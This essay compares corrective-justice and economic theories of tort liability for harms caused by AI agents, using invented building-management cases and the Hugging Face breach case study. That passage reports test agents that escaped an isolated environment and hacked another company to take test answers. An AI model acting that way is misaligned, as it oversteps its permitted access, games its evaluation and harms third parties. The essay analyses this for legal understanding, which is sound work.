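# Corrective justice versus efficient loss allocation for harms caused by AI agents

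## The question and three test cases

Corrective justice and efficient loss allocation are two theories of when one person should pay for another's injury. Under corrective justice, someone who wrongfully injures another owes that person repair. Under efficient loss allocation, accident losses should fall wherever that minimizes the combined cost of harm, precaution, risk-bearing and administration. Lawyers, philosophers and economists developed both theories for accidents that people cause, such as car crashes, falls and exploding bottles. AI agents now cause harm too, and it is sometimes hard to find a person who did anything wrong.

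An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or other systems without anyone approving each step. A system that reads the user's inbox, books a flight and pays with a stored card is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an email for the user to send is not. Up to four parties matter when an agent causes harm: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who puts the agent into service; the user, who gives it a task; and the bystander, who is harmed without having dealt with any of the others. One company can be developer, deployer and user at once.

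### What a claimant has to prove

Tort law lets someone who has suffered harm hold another party responsible in a civil court, usually without any contract between them. By default, a loss stays with the person who suffers it. To shift it to someone else, that person has to bring a claim and give the court a legally recognised reason. The usual remedy is damages, a sum of money meant to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the injury. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.

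Most accident claims are claims in negligence, which makes a party liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove four things, each as more likely than not:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care, as a driver does to other people on the road. Courts readily find a duty where someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury. They are much slower to find one where the only loss is financial.
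- **Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done in the same position. The test is objective, so a developer that honestly did its best can still be in breach.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless in the first place.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered an actual loss. A near miss supports no negligence claim, however reckless the defendant was.

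A claimant must prove all four elements to win. In cases involving AI agents, breach is likely to be the hardest to prove, because the developer or deployer usually holds the test results, activity logs and internal warnings that would show it.

Three other kinds of liability relax these requirements in different ways. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, whether or not it took reasonable care. A firm that demolishes buildings with explosives pays for the neighbour's cracked wall even if its crew did everything right. The neighbour doesn't have to prove a breach but still has to prove that the blast cracked the wall. Courts apply this rule only to a fairly short list of activities.

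Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. Lawyers often describe it as strict, and it is for manufacturing defects. If a bottle leaves the factory cracked, the maker pays for the harm it causes, however good the quality control was. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to a negligence test. A flaw in an AI model is normally present in every copy, so it resembles a design defect more than a manufacturing defect. Legal systems also differ on whether software counts as a product.

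Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a delivery driver runs a red light on the job and hits a cyclist, the employer pays, even if it hired and trained the driver with perfect care. But the employer is vicariously liable only if the driver committed a wrong, which makes the doctrine hard to apply to AI agents. To treat an agent like an employee, a court would have to say what it means for software to act wrongfully.

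The injured person also cannot sue the agent itself, because only a legal person can be a defendant. A legal person is a human being, or a body such as a company that the law treats as able to own property and answer in court. An AI agent is not a legal person, and it owns nothing from which to pay damages. Companies are artificial too, but statutes let them own assets and act through directors. Some human or organisation must therefore bear any loss that an agent causes, and the victim bears it if nobody else has to pay.

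### The breach of Hugging Face

A real case shows how much of this is unsettled. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected an intruder in its production systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent system and that it did not know which model powered the system. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

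OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it ran the test without the safeguards that normally keep them away from high-risk cyber activity. The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment, but they got out onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to take them, though OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company.

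Most of the known harm fell on Hugging Face. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace the credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, and it advised users to change their access tokens as a precaution. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI later said that its agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident and had changed nothing in two of them. The known costs were mainly staff time, specialist help and disruption. A duty of care in negligence is least certain for losses of this kind.

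Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That would be no defence to a negligence claim, which does not require intent to harm. Without making a legal claim, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

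The lawsuit came from someone else, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC as saying this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its rogue systems.

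Much of the dispute concerns what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that the agents took administrator control of an internal system used in the tests on 26 June, that OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July, and that it resumed the tests on 7 July (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). About 700 agents then took part in the break-in at Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. LASST concludes that OpenAI employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (complaint, quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects.

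But people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice the hacking until after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its own security team discovered the activity. If the Reuters sources are right, it will be hard to show that anyone at OpenAI knew of this particular attack while it was going on. The allegation about early July would not be affected. Taking a system offline does suggest that OpenAI knew something had gone wrong with it, but does not by itself show that anyone had traced the trouble to the agents or expected them to do it again.

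Knowledge matters here because LASST relies on a California computer crime statute that covers a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else's access. LASST also alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly, citing a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that some agents' written reasoning treated their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Whether text that a model generates can count as a company's knowledge is unsettled, which may be why LASST also alleges that OpenAI's staff knew. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a defendant such as OpenAI from pleading that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case.

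Even if LASST won completely, Hugging Face would still bear its own loss. LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's systems without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents, and does not ask for damages. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than in negligence. That law requires LASST to show an injury of its own, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the breach. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting.

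By 3 October, four days after the filing, an OpenAI spokesperson had called the suit "completely without merit", and no court had ruled on any of the allegations. The day after LASST sued, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

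### Three test cases

The Hugging Face breach is an awkward test for a theory of liability because the parties dispute the facts that matter most and OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. Invented cases with fixed facts and separate roles are therefore useful.

Suppose an AI agent runs the heating and lighting of an office building. One company, the developer, trained the model. A second, the deployer, built it into a building-management service. The building's manager, the user, has told the agent to cut the energy bill. On a freezing night, the agent does something that shuts off the heating cables under the pavement outside. A courier walking past, who has never dealt with any of the three, slips on the ice and breaks a hip. The courier's medical bills and lost wages come to $200,000. The three test cases involve the same injury and the same sum, and differ only in the conduct that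 led to them.

**The careless case.** Two weeks before release, the developer's testers report that the model sometimes switches off safety equipment when it has a savings target to meet. They recommend a fix that would take a month. Managers read the report, release the model on schedule and tell nobody. The deployer and the user take every reasonable precaution. Negligence law can deal with this case if the courier's lawyers obtain the report. If LASST is right about what OpenAI knew in early July, the Hugging Face breach is a case of this kind.

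**The all-careful case.** The developer tested for this behaviour and found no sign of it. The deployer blocked the agent from switching off anything marked as safety equipment, and the user marked the cables correctly. The agent then moved a routine restart of the control system to the hours when electricity was cheapest. The restart left the cables off because of a combination of settings that nobody had reason to foresee. A negligence claim fails because nobody breached a duty of care, so the courier bears the whole $200,000 loss. Under strict liability the developer, the deployer or the user would pay instead, but the lawmaker would first have to choose which.

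**The scattered-fault case.** The developer's manual didn't mention that the model sometimes treats equipment with unclear names as optional. The deployer's service put its warnings about switched-off equipment in a morning summary instead of sending them at once. The user had entered the cables in the system as "aux 3". None of these lapses would have hurt anyone without the other two. Each party can truthfully say that its own lapse was small and that either of the others could have prevented the fall. The courier may be able to show that the accident would not have happened without each lapse, but may still lose if the court finds that none of them, taken alone, fell below reasonable care. If the court finds that all three did, it has to decide how to divide the damages.

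When the injury happens, the courier cannot tell which of these cases applies, because the developer may or may not have a report on file.

In all three cases, someone bears a $200,000 loss. It may be the courier, one or more of the three companies, or a larger group that pays through prices, insurance premiums or taxes. The question is who should bear it and why. In the careless case, the developer should pay whether the reason is that it wronged the courier or that it could have prevented the fall most cheaply. The choice of reason can matter more in the other two cases, where perhaps nobody wronged the courier but someone could still have prevented the fall most cheaply.

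## Corrective justice: the wrongdoer's duty to repair

The idea that a wrongdoer should pay because of the wrong, whatever further good the payment does, goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguished two kinds of justice. Distributive justice divides something among people in proportion to some measure, as partners divide their firm's funds according to what each put in. Corrective justice concerns what one person has done to another. The judge ignores the parties' general merits, so a man who defrauds another owes the same amount whichever of them is the better person.

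Aristotle explained the judge's task with arithmetic. Suppose two people hold 10 each and one takes 3 from the other, leaving them with 13 and 7. The judge makes the taker return the 3, so each has 10 again. The equal starting shares represent the parties' equality before the judge, not their wealth, so a poor man who steals from a rich one still has to give the money back.

This works better for theft than for accidents. In the careless case, the developer cost the courier $200,000 but did not gain that amount, and Aristotle himself admitted that "gain" is an odd word for what someone gets by wounding another person. The Toronto legal theorist Ernest Weinrib (1994), in *The Gains and Losses of Corrective Justice*, treats the gain as normative, meaning that a careless party has allowed itself more freedom than the other's rights permit, whether or not it ends up richer. According to the Stanford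 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the American philosopher Jules Coleman at first wanted to cancel wrongful gains as well as wrongful losses, but later emphasized repairing the effects of the wrong. Coleman (1995), in *The Practice of Corrective Justice*, defends the principle that whoever is responsible for another person's wrongful loss has a duty to repair it.

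Coleman contrasts this duty with what people owe the victims of a hurricane. Everyone in the community has a reason to help them, although nobody caused the storm. When one person wrongfully causes another's loss, only the wrongdoer has a duty to repair it.

### Distribution and punishment

Distributive questions are about who should have how much of something, while corrective questions are about whether something should go back from one person to another. The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner insists on the word "back". In *What is Tort Law For?*, Gardner (2011) points out that a rule can depend on past events and still be distributive. "Finders keepers" is such a rule, because it settles who gets a thing in the first place and returns nothing to anyone. If a court made the developer pay because the developer was richer than the courier, the court would be doing distributive justice.

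Retributive justice treats wrongdoing as a reason for punishment rather than repair. Either can be due without the other. If the developer's managers had read the testers' report and released the model anyway, but nobody had fallen, a retributivist might want to fine them for recklessness, though there would be no loss to repair. Suppose instead that the courier did fall, and that releasing the model a month early earned the developer $5 million. A fine might reflect that profit, but the developer would still owe the courier $200,000, because the courier's loss sets the amount. A fine would also go to the state and leave the courier with the medical bills.

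The case for making wrongdoers pay their victims can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. People owe each other duties not to injure one another in certain ways, for example through carelessness.
2. Someone who breaches such a duty and injures another person has wronged that person in particular.
3. The wrongdoer then owes that person repair.
4. The state may enforce the debt.

Critics have attacked all four.

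### Where the duties come from

The argument starts from a set of duties that Coleman doesn't try to specify. He says his principle needs three further accounts: what counts as a loss, what makes a loss wrongful and what makes someone responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares corrective justice to retribution, where the principle that serious crimes deserve punishment doesn't include a list of crimes either.

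*Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice* (Weinrib, 2001) starts from what lawyers take for granted when one person sues another. Each party is a person who can pursue purposes but has no legal duty to pursue any particular one, however worthy. Their duties to each other are therefore negative, meaning that they must not interfere with each other's rights but need not help each other. The same reasoning applies to the objective standard of care. If a developer's inexperience lowered the standard, the developer's limits would determine how much safety the other party was entitled to.

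Arthur Ripstein develops a similar view from Kant. People use their bodies and property to pursue their purposes, so each person is entitled to have both free from interference by others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this account directly explains why negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. Suppose the courier's employer loses a contract because the courier is in hospital. The employer is worse off, but the developer injured the courier's body, and the employer has no right to that, so on Ripstein's view the developer has not wronged the employer.

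Courts and legislatures have to work out how many weeks of testing an AI agent needs before release, and corrective justice largely takes their answer as given. Its defenders can reply that a theory of repair doesn't have to be a theory of duty. People can agree that borrowers should repay their debts without knowing who has borrowed what. That seems right, but this limit makes the theory less useful for a new technology, where people disagree most about what counts as reasonable care. The careless case avoids the difficulty, since releasing a model with a known dangerous flaw and telling nobody would breach almost any standard of care.

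### Why the wrong connects two people

Weinrib argues that the law can single out two people and link them as plaintiff and defendant because one has suffered the same injustice that the other has done. He calls this correlativity. The developer's carelessness and the courier's injury together make up a single wrong, and neither is enough for liability without the other.

Courts reason in this way when they ask whether the defendant was careless towards this plaintiff, and whether the injury was the kind the defendant should have guarded against. Weinrib argues that economic theories cannot explain why courts ask these questions. An economist can say that the developer should pay somebody, to encourage care, and that the courier should receive something, to make a lawsuit worth bringing. Those are separate reasons, and neither explains why the developer owes the money to the courier.

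Economists reply that two-party lawsuits are partly a historical accident and partly a convenient way to enforce safety, because the person bringing the case has money at stake. They add that antitrust law also uses such lawsuits, even where no private quarrel is at issue. Corrective justice theorists answer that the usefulness of two-party lawsuits does not explain why judges consider only what happened between the two parties. This answer is convincing as an account of how judges reason, but it does less to show that they should keep reasoning that way, since a coherent practice can still be worth replacing.

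### The problem of luck

If careless people owe a duty to repair only when they hurt someone, luck decides which of them owe it. Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, imagines two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a bargain advertised in a shoe shop. Fortune drives on, but Fate hits a motorcyclist called Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. The drivers were equally careless, yet Fate faces ruin and Fortune pays nothing. Goldberg and Zipursky (2007), in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, observe that luck also enters in other ways, since some drivers are less skilled than others through no fault of their own and some victims are unusually fragile.

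A defender of corrective justice can reply that Waldron should compare Fate with Hurt, not with Fortune, because the dispute is between Fate and Hurt. Hurt was unlucky too, and if Fate doesn't pay, Hurt bears the entire loss, though of the two only Fate was careless. The size of the damages also doesn't reflect Fate's character, so one can accept that he behaved no worse than Fortune and still think that Hurt's injury is more his responsibility than Hurt's.

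*Accident Law for Egalitarians* accepts that corrective justice can be separated from other kinds of justice in this way, but argues that anyone who wants to reduce the role of luck should refuse to separate them. If every careless driver paid into a fund according to the risk they had created, and the fund paid Hurt, Hurt would get the same money and nobody would be ruined. The defender has shown that Fate should bear the loss before Hurt does, but not that Fate should bear it alone when Fortune and thousands of other careless drivers could share it. Liability insurance already spreads much of the cost, but Waldron asks whether the liability it covers is fair.

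The objection has less force against the developer in the careless case. Its managers had two weeks and a written warning, while the driver only glanced at a shop window. A developer whose model runs in thousands of buildings over many winters is also less exposed to chance than a single driver, because sooner or later someone is likely to fall. Luck still plays some part, since a rival that ignored an identical warning but happened to sell only in warm cities would owe nothing for falls on icy pavements.

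### Why a breach leaves a debt

Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, objected that corrective justice explains nothing. Tort law makes wrongdoers pay for the losses they wrongfully cause. Posner argued that saying it does this for the sake of corrective justice only restates the rule, while economists at least offer a reason for it.

Gardner thinks Posner went too far but found a real gap. To fill it, he argues that the reasons against injuring someone remain after the injury and now support a duty to repair it. He calls this the continuity thesis.

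He illustrates the thesis with an example from the philosopher Neil MacCormick. A teacher promises to take his children to the beach today, but has to spend the day getting a student out of serious trouble. A duty cannot be partly performed, so the teacher has failed to perform his, but he can still partly satisfy the reasons behind it. One reason for going was to avoid disappointing the children, and a trip tomorrow would still limit their disappointment. The teacher therefore has a new duty to do the next best thing, even though he was right to help the student.

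The same reasoning applies to the courier. One reason to take care around other people is that injuries make their lives worse. That is also a reason to pay for the courier's operation and lost wages after the fall. Payment can't undo the broken hip, but it limits how much worse the courier's life becomes.

This answers Posner, because it bases the duty to repair on reasons that are not about repair. But it also means that corrective justice cannot stand entirely on its own, although Weinrib would like it to, because the reason the developer must pay depends on the reason it had to be careful.

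The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty when it compares Gardner with Weinrib. Gardner's account is about wrongdoers and their reasons, and the victim seems almost incidental, so it is unclear why the developer owes the money to the courier in particular. Gardner replies that the original duty existed to protect the victim's interests, which is why the victim had a right to its performance. When the duty to take care gives way to a duty to repair, the victim's right carries over to the new duty.

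### Why repair takes the form of money

Payment may seem a strange form of repair, since money doesn't heal injuries. Gardner explains its use partly on practical grounds. A court can supervise a payment more easily than most other kinds of help, and can take the money from a bank account if the defendant refuses to cooperate. Payment also spares the two sides from working together after they have fallen out.

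Money can come close to repairing the courier's financial losses by covering medical bills and lost wages in full, but it can't take away pain. Gardner concedes that the continuity thesis mostly fails to explain damages for pain and suffering. He thinks these damages exist mainly to calm the victim's resentment, and that they can do so because they resemble repair, in that the wrongdoer pays and the amount depends on the injury. A lottery win of the same size would not calm that resentment.

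### Enforcement and civil recourse

Civil recourse theory, a rival to corrective justice, starts from losses that money cannot repair. Benjamin Zipursky introduced it in 2003 and has since developed it with John Goldberg. They agree with Weinrib that a tort is a wrong between two particular people, but disagree about what a court does when it awards damages. In corrective justice, the court enforces a duty of repair that the wrongdoer owes the victim, while in civil recourse theory it gives the victim the power to make a demand on the wrongdoer. The state owes victims that power because it forbids them to act against the wrongdoer themselves. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that the wrongdoer has no duty to pay damages until the victim sues and wins, although other scholars dispute this.

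The breach of Hugging Face illustrates the disagreement. If OpenAI wronged Hugging Face, then under corrective justice it would already owe repair, even though Hugging Face has not sued. Under civil recourse theory, OpenAI would not yet owe damages, but Hugging Face would have a power to demand them in court, which it has so far not used.

Posner and Guido Calabresi, another founder of the economic analysis of law, have both called the principle of civil recourse empty, because everyone already knows that plaintiffs bring lawsuits. New Zealand poses a harder problem for the principle, because it abolished negligence claims for personal injury and replaced them with a public insurance scheme. If victims have a right to recourse against wrongdoers, New Zealand seems to be violating it, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most scholars think a state may make such a change.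 If the right exists only where a state chooses to grant it, defenders of the theory can no longer argue that states owe their citizens recourse. The New Zealand example is less of a problem for corrective justice, at least in the modest form that a state *may* enforce the wrongdoer's duty to repair, because New Zealand has chosen not to enforce it.

One objection to this claim is that a duty of repair seems personal, and a wrongdoer whose bank account is emptied by court order has hardly done the right thing. Gardner replies that one person can perform a duty on another's behalf, as an insurer does when it pays what a policyholder owes. A court that takes money from an unwilling wrongdoer likewise carries out the repair for them. Gardner admits that it is hard to explain how this is possible, and does not try to explain it fully.

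Enforcement is also expensive, and Gardner concedes much to his opponents on this point. He argues that if tort law turned out to be a bad way of getting wrongdoers to repair their wrongs, corrective justice itself would be a reason to abolish it. He also thinks that a state which offers this kind of justice must distribute access to it fairly. *Distributing Corrective Justice* (Stone, 2022) examines this argument. Access could decide the courier's case, which depends on having lawyers who can obtain the testers' report.

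### What the developer owes the courier

The careless case is easy for corrective justice once the report is in evidence. The developer breached its duty of care by releasing the model with a flaw it knew about, and that flaw led to the courier's injury. The developer therefore owes the courier the full $200,000. The deployer and the user wronged nobody, so they owe nothing, even if they are richer or better insured.

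An AI agent's involvement changes little here, because the harm can be traced to a careless human decision. In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) applies corrective justice to machines that learn and adapt, and argues that negligent design or use is the wrongdoing that liability requires. If the harm comes from behaviour that nobody could have foreseen, as in the all-careful case, existing law treats it much like a natural event. The courier would then need a justice-based argument for strict liability.

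Suppose a wealthy stranger reads about the courier in the careless case and sends a cheque for $200,000. The money pays the courier's bills, and for many victims that would matter more than anything else. A supporter of corrective justice has to explain what is still missing.

Part of the answer is that the stranger was being generous, while the developer had a debt. The courier had no right to the stranger's money and should presumably be grateful for it, but need not be grateful to a wrongdoer for paying what it owes. The stranger has also done nothing to put the developer's conduct right. For Gardner, repairing a wrong makes the wrong itself less bad, and only the wrongdoer, or someone acting on its behalf, can do that. This puts some strain on his continuity thesis, because if the reason for paying is to limit the damage to the courier's life, the stranger's cheque does that just as well.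 But the cheque doesn't mean that the developer, having broken the courier's hip, did what it still could about it.

The courier might also want the developer to answer for what happened. A claim against the developer could reveal the testers' report and the managers' decision to go ahead, which would both stay in the files if the stranger paid instead. But most tort cases settle before trial, so a claim might not reveal them either.

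## Efficient loss allocation: placing losses where they cost least

If a stranger pays the courier's $200,000, the loss has moved but has not shrunk. The hip is still broken, and the developer has no more reason than before to fix its next model. Economists who study liability want to know how to reduce losses, and they treat rules about who pays as one tool for doing so, alongside safety regulation, taxes and fines.

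Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) was the first book-length statement of this approach. Coleman (2005) argues in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* that the book changed tort theory mainly by changing its question. Lawyers had asked whether one person should compensate another for a particular injury, while Calabresi asked what a society should do about accidents in general. He answered that it should reduce what they cost. This means tolerating some accidents, because people as a whole are better off putting up with an accident that would cost more to prevent than to suffer.

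### Three kinds of cost

Calabresi divided the costs of accidents into three groups. Primary costs are the harm itself and what people spend to avoid it, such as the courier's broken hip and the deployer's safeguards. Secondary costs depend on who bears the loss. The courier might lose a home over a $200,000 bill, but a deployer with 10,000 customers could cover it by charging each of them $20 more. Tertiary costs are the expense of running the system, including lawyers' fees, the parties' time and the courts.

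Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, objects to the idea of secondary costs. In Posner's view, an insurer's payment to an accident victim transfers money without using anything up, so a victim's failure to obtain compensation is not a further cost either. The only real cost is the overhead in the premium when people insure themselves. This criticism is fair if the courier has good insurance, but an uninsured courier who loses a home suffers a hardship that 10,000 customers paying $20 each would not. Steven Shavell (2005) counts that burden in the survey *Liability for Accidents*. In the ideal outcome Shavell describes, risk-averse people end up with the same wealth whether or not an accident happens.

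Administrative costs affect where a loss should start. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that the law should leave an accident loss with the victim unless there was a good reason to move it, because moving it costs money. Calabresi (2005), in *Neologisms Revisited*, replies that this starting point is obviously the cheapest only if the sole aim is to save on administration. If another aim is to deter careless injurers, and injurers are usually at fault but proving it is expensive, it may be cheaper to charge injurers from the start and move the loss back to the victim in the few cases that call for it. This may apply to an AI developer that keeps the test results in its own files, though someone would first have to show that developers are usually at fault.

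### Deterring accidents and spreading their cost

To deter accidents, the law has to put their cost on people who can prevent them, but spreading that cost means dividing it among many people, most of whom could not have prevented anything. A public fund that compensated every pedestrian who fell on ice would spread the courier's loss, but the deployer would save nothing by fitting a safeguard. A fine would give the deployer a reason to fit one but would not compensate the courier.

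When Calabresi began writing, most American tort scholars cared about compensation and thought insurance left no role for deterrence, since a careless driver's insurer pays the victim. Calabresi argued that insurance may weaken individuals' incentives, but that liability can still discourage a whole category of activity, an effect he called "category deterrence". If insurers had to pay for every fall that an automated building system caused, they would charge more to cover such systems. Some owners would then keep a human caretaker instead, even if no deployer became more careful.

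In principle, separate institutions could handle deterrence and compensation. For example, careless drivers like Fate and Fortune could pay into a fund, and injured people could claim from it. A lawsuit uses one payment for both purposes, and the right amount for one may be wrong for the other. Suppose each injury causes a $200,000 loss, but only one victim in four sues and wins. A developer that pays each of these victims $200,000 expects to pay $50,000 per injury, which is too little to make it take proper care. If a court made it pay $800,000 each time, its incentive would be right, but those victims would each receive four times their loss.

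Some losses are also hard to spread through liability. *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi* (2014) lists correlated risks and catastrophic losses among the difficulties. Risks are correlated when many losses are likely to occur together, as they might if thousands of buildings ran the same faulty model on the same freezing night.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi's best-known proposal for reducing primary costs is to place a loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can reduce the expected cost of an accident (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability) at the lowest cost. This may not be the party people would naturally say caused the accident. When a car hits a pedestrian, people tend to see the harm as a cost of driving. Calabresi asked why it isn't a cost of walking, since it took both a driver and a pedestrian for the accident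 to happen.

In the all-careful case, nobody had reason to foresee the combination of settings that left the heating cables off. The deployer may still be better placed than the other companies to discover such combinations, because it can see how its service behaves in every building that uses it, while the user sees one building and the courier sees none. If the deployer has to pay for falls, it has a reason to look for similar faults, even where no court would have blamed it for not looking.

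Lawmakers often won't know who the cheapest cost avoider is. In that case, Calabresi suggests placing the loss on the "best briber", the party who can most easily find the cheapest cost avoider and pay it to act. A deployer that has contracts with both the developer and the user might qualify. Calabresi ranks the alternatives by how much a lawmaker needs to know. From most to least, they are prohibiting particular conduct, judging fault, choosing the party best able to decide about precautions, and choosing the best briber.

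Shavell points out that this idea is limited because it assumes either party could prevent the accident alone by taking a single step, so that only one of them should act. In many accidents, the best result requires some care from both, as when the driver slows down and the pedestrian looks before crossing. Picking one party is then not enough, because the law also has to decide how much care each should take.

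### How much care is enough

Economists find a standard of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of adequate precautions (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Under this test, known as the Hand formula, a defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than PL.

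Precautions usually come in degrees, so economists apply the formula to each additional amount of care. Shavell writes *x* for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* for the harm. The aim is to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Another dollar of care is worth spending if it reduces expected harm, *p*(*x*)*h*, by more than a dollar. Spending should stop when the next dollar would reduce expected harm by exactly a dollar, which is where −*p*′(*x*)*h* = 1.

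Suppose a deployer is about to put into service an agent that could cause a harm of $1,000,000. The deployer can do nothing or buy one of two safeguards.

| Cost of safeguard | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $20,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $35,000 | 0.8% | $8,000 | $43,000 |

The $20,000 safeguard is the best choice. It reduces expected harm by $40,000. The $35,000 safeguard costs $15,000 more but reduces expected harm by only $2,000 more. A court would miss this if it compared the $35,000 safeguard only with having no safeguard, because the $42,000 reduction in expected harm exceeds the safeguard's full cost.

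Even with the best safeguard, $10,000 of expected harm remains. This is the residual loss, the harm expected even after everyone has taken reasonable care. Neither of the deployer's options would reduce it at an acceptable cost, but someone still has to bear it.

In the careless case, the Hand formula can lead to the uncomfortable conclusion that the developer did not have to wait for the fix. Suppose again that releasing the model a month early earned the developer $5 million, and that a delay would have cost society the same amount. Waiting would be justified only if it prevented more than $5 million of expected harm, or 25 injuries like the courier's. If the managers had good reason to expect ten, the formula would not require them to wait. The developer would still be negligent, because it told nobody about the flaw and a warning would have cost almost nothing.

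Many theorists reject this way of defining reasonable care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the formula weighs the developer's benefit against the courier's injury as if both fell on the same person. People may risk their own safety for profit, but they may owe more caution to someone else. An economist can reply that courts have to set some standard, and that one that ignored the cost of precautions would forbid almost everything. Costs must therefore count, but it doesn't follow that a dollar of the developer's profit should count as much as a dollar of the courier's injury.

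If the Hand formula sets the standard, negligence and strict liability lead a rational deployer to the same safeguard. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for its safeguard and for any harm, so its expected costs are the totals in the table, and it chooses the smallest. Under negligence, suppose the court defines reasonable care as buying the $20,000 safeguard. If the deployer buys nothing, it faces expected damages of $50,000. If it buys the safeguard, it pays $20,000 and owes nothing more, so it has no reason to spend $35,000.

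A court needs less information under strict liability than under negligence. Shavell notes that under strict liability the court only has to observe the harm, while under negligence it also has to determine the best level of care and what the deployer actually did. The negligence standard therefore leaves out anything the court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and a deployer's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read the agent's activity logs. A strictly liable deployer has a reason to make sure its staff read the logs well, because it pays for the harm if they miss something.

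A court can also set the standard too high. If it required the $35,000 safeguard, the deployer would spend less by buying the $20,000 one and accepting expected damages of $10,000, for a total of $30,000. The deployer would then pay for every harm it caused, as it would under strict liability.

### How much activity is too much

Injurers choose how much of an activity to do as well as how carefully to do it. Drivers, for example, choose how far to drive as well as how fast, and even careful drivers have accidents. According to *Sharing Residual Liability*, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two liability rules have different effects on how much of an activity injurers choose to do.

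Under negligence, drivers who take reasonable care owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit. When they decide whether to make a trip, they consider their own enjoyment and expenses but not the risk to pedestrians, so they sometimes make trips that are worth less to them than the expected harm. Under strict liability, they have to pay for that harm and will make only the trips that are worth it.

The same thing can happen with the deployer's agent. Suppose deploying the agent is worth $25,000 to the deployer before it pays for a safeguard. Under negligence, the deployer buys the $20,000 safeguard, keeps $5,000 and goes ahead. Bystanders bear the residual loss of $10,000, so society as a whole loses $5,000. Under strict liability, the deployer would also have to cover the $10,000, so it would expect to lose $5,000 and would cancel the deployment.

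If the deployment were worth $40,000, it would go ahead under both rules, and society would gain $10,000. The rules would lead to different decisions only if it were worth between $20,000 and $30,000. That range grows with the residual loss, so the choice of rule matters most for activities that remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. The comparison assumes that the deployer receives the full benefit of the deployment. If others benefited too, strict liability might prevent a worthwhile deployment.

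Where the injurer sells a product or service, the effect comes through prices. Shavell gives the example of taxi drivers. Under negligence, competition keeps fares down to the cost of running a careful taxi. Fares leave out the expected cost of injuries to pedestrians, so people take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers add that cost to the fare and demand falls. A building-management service that ran on an AI agent would likewise cost more under strict liability, and some building owners would decide it wasn't worth the price.

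Courts could in theory treat excessive activity as negligence, but they would then have to decide how many miles a particular person should drive, or whether an AI agent should have been deployed in a particular building at all. Shavell suggests that the difficulty of these judgments may explain why courts mostly don't try. Strict liability leaves the decision to the deployer, which knows better than a court what the deployment is worth to it.

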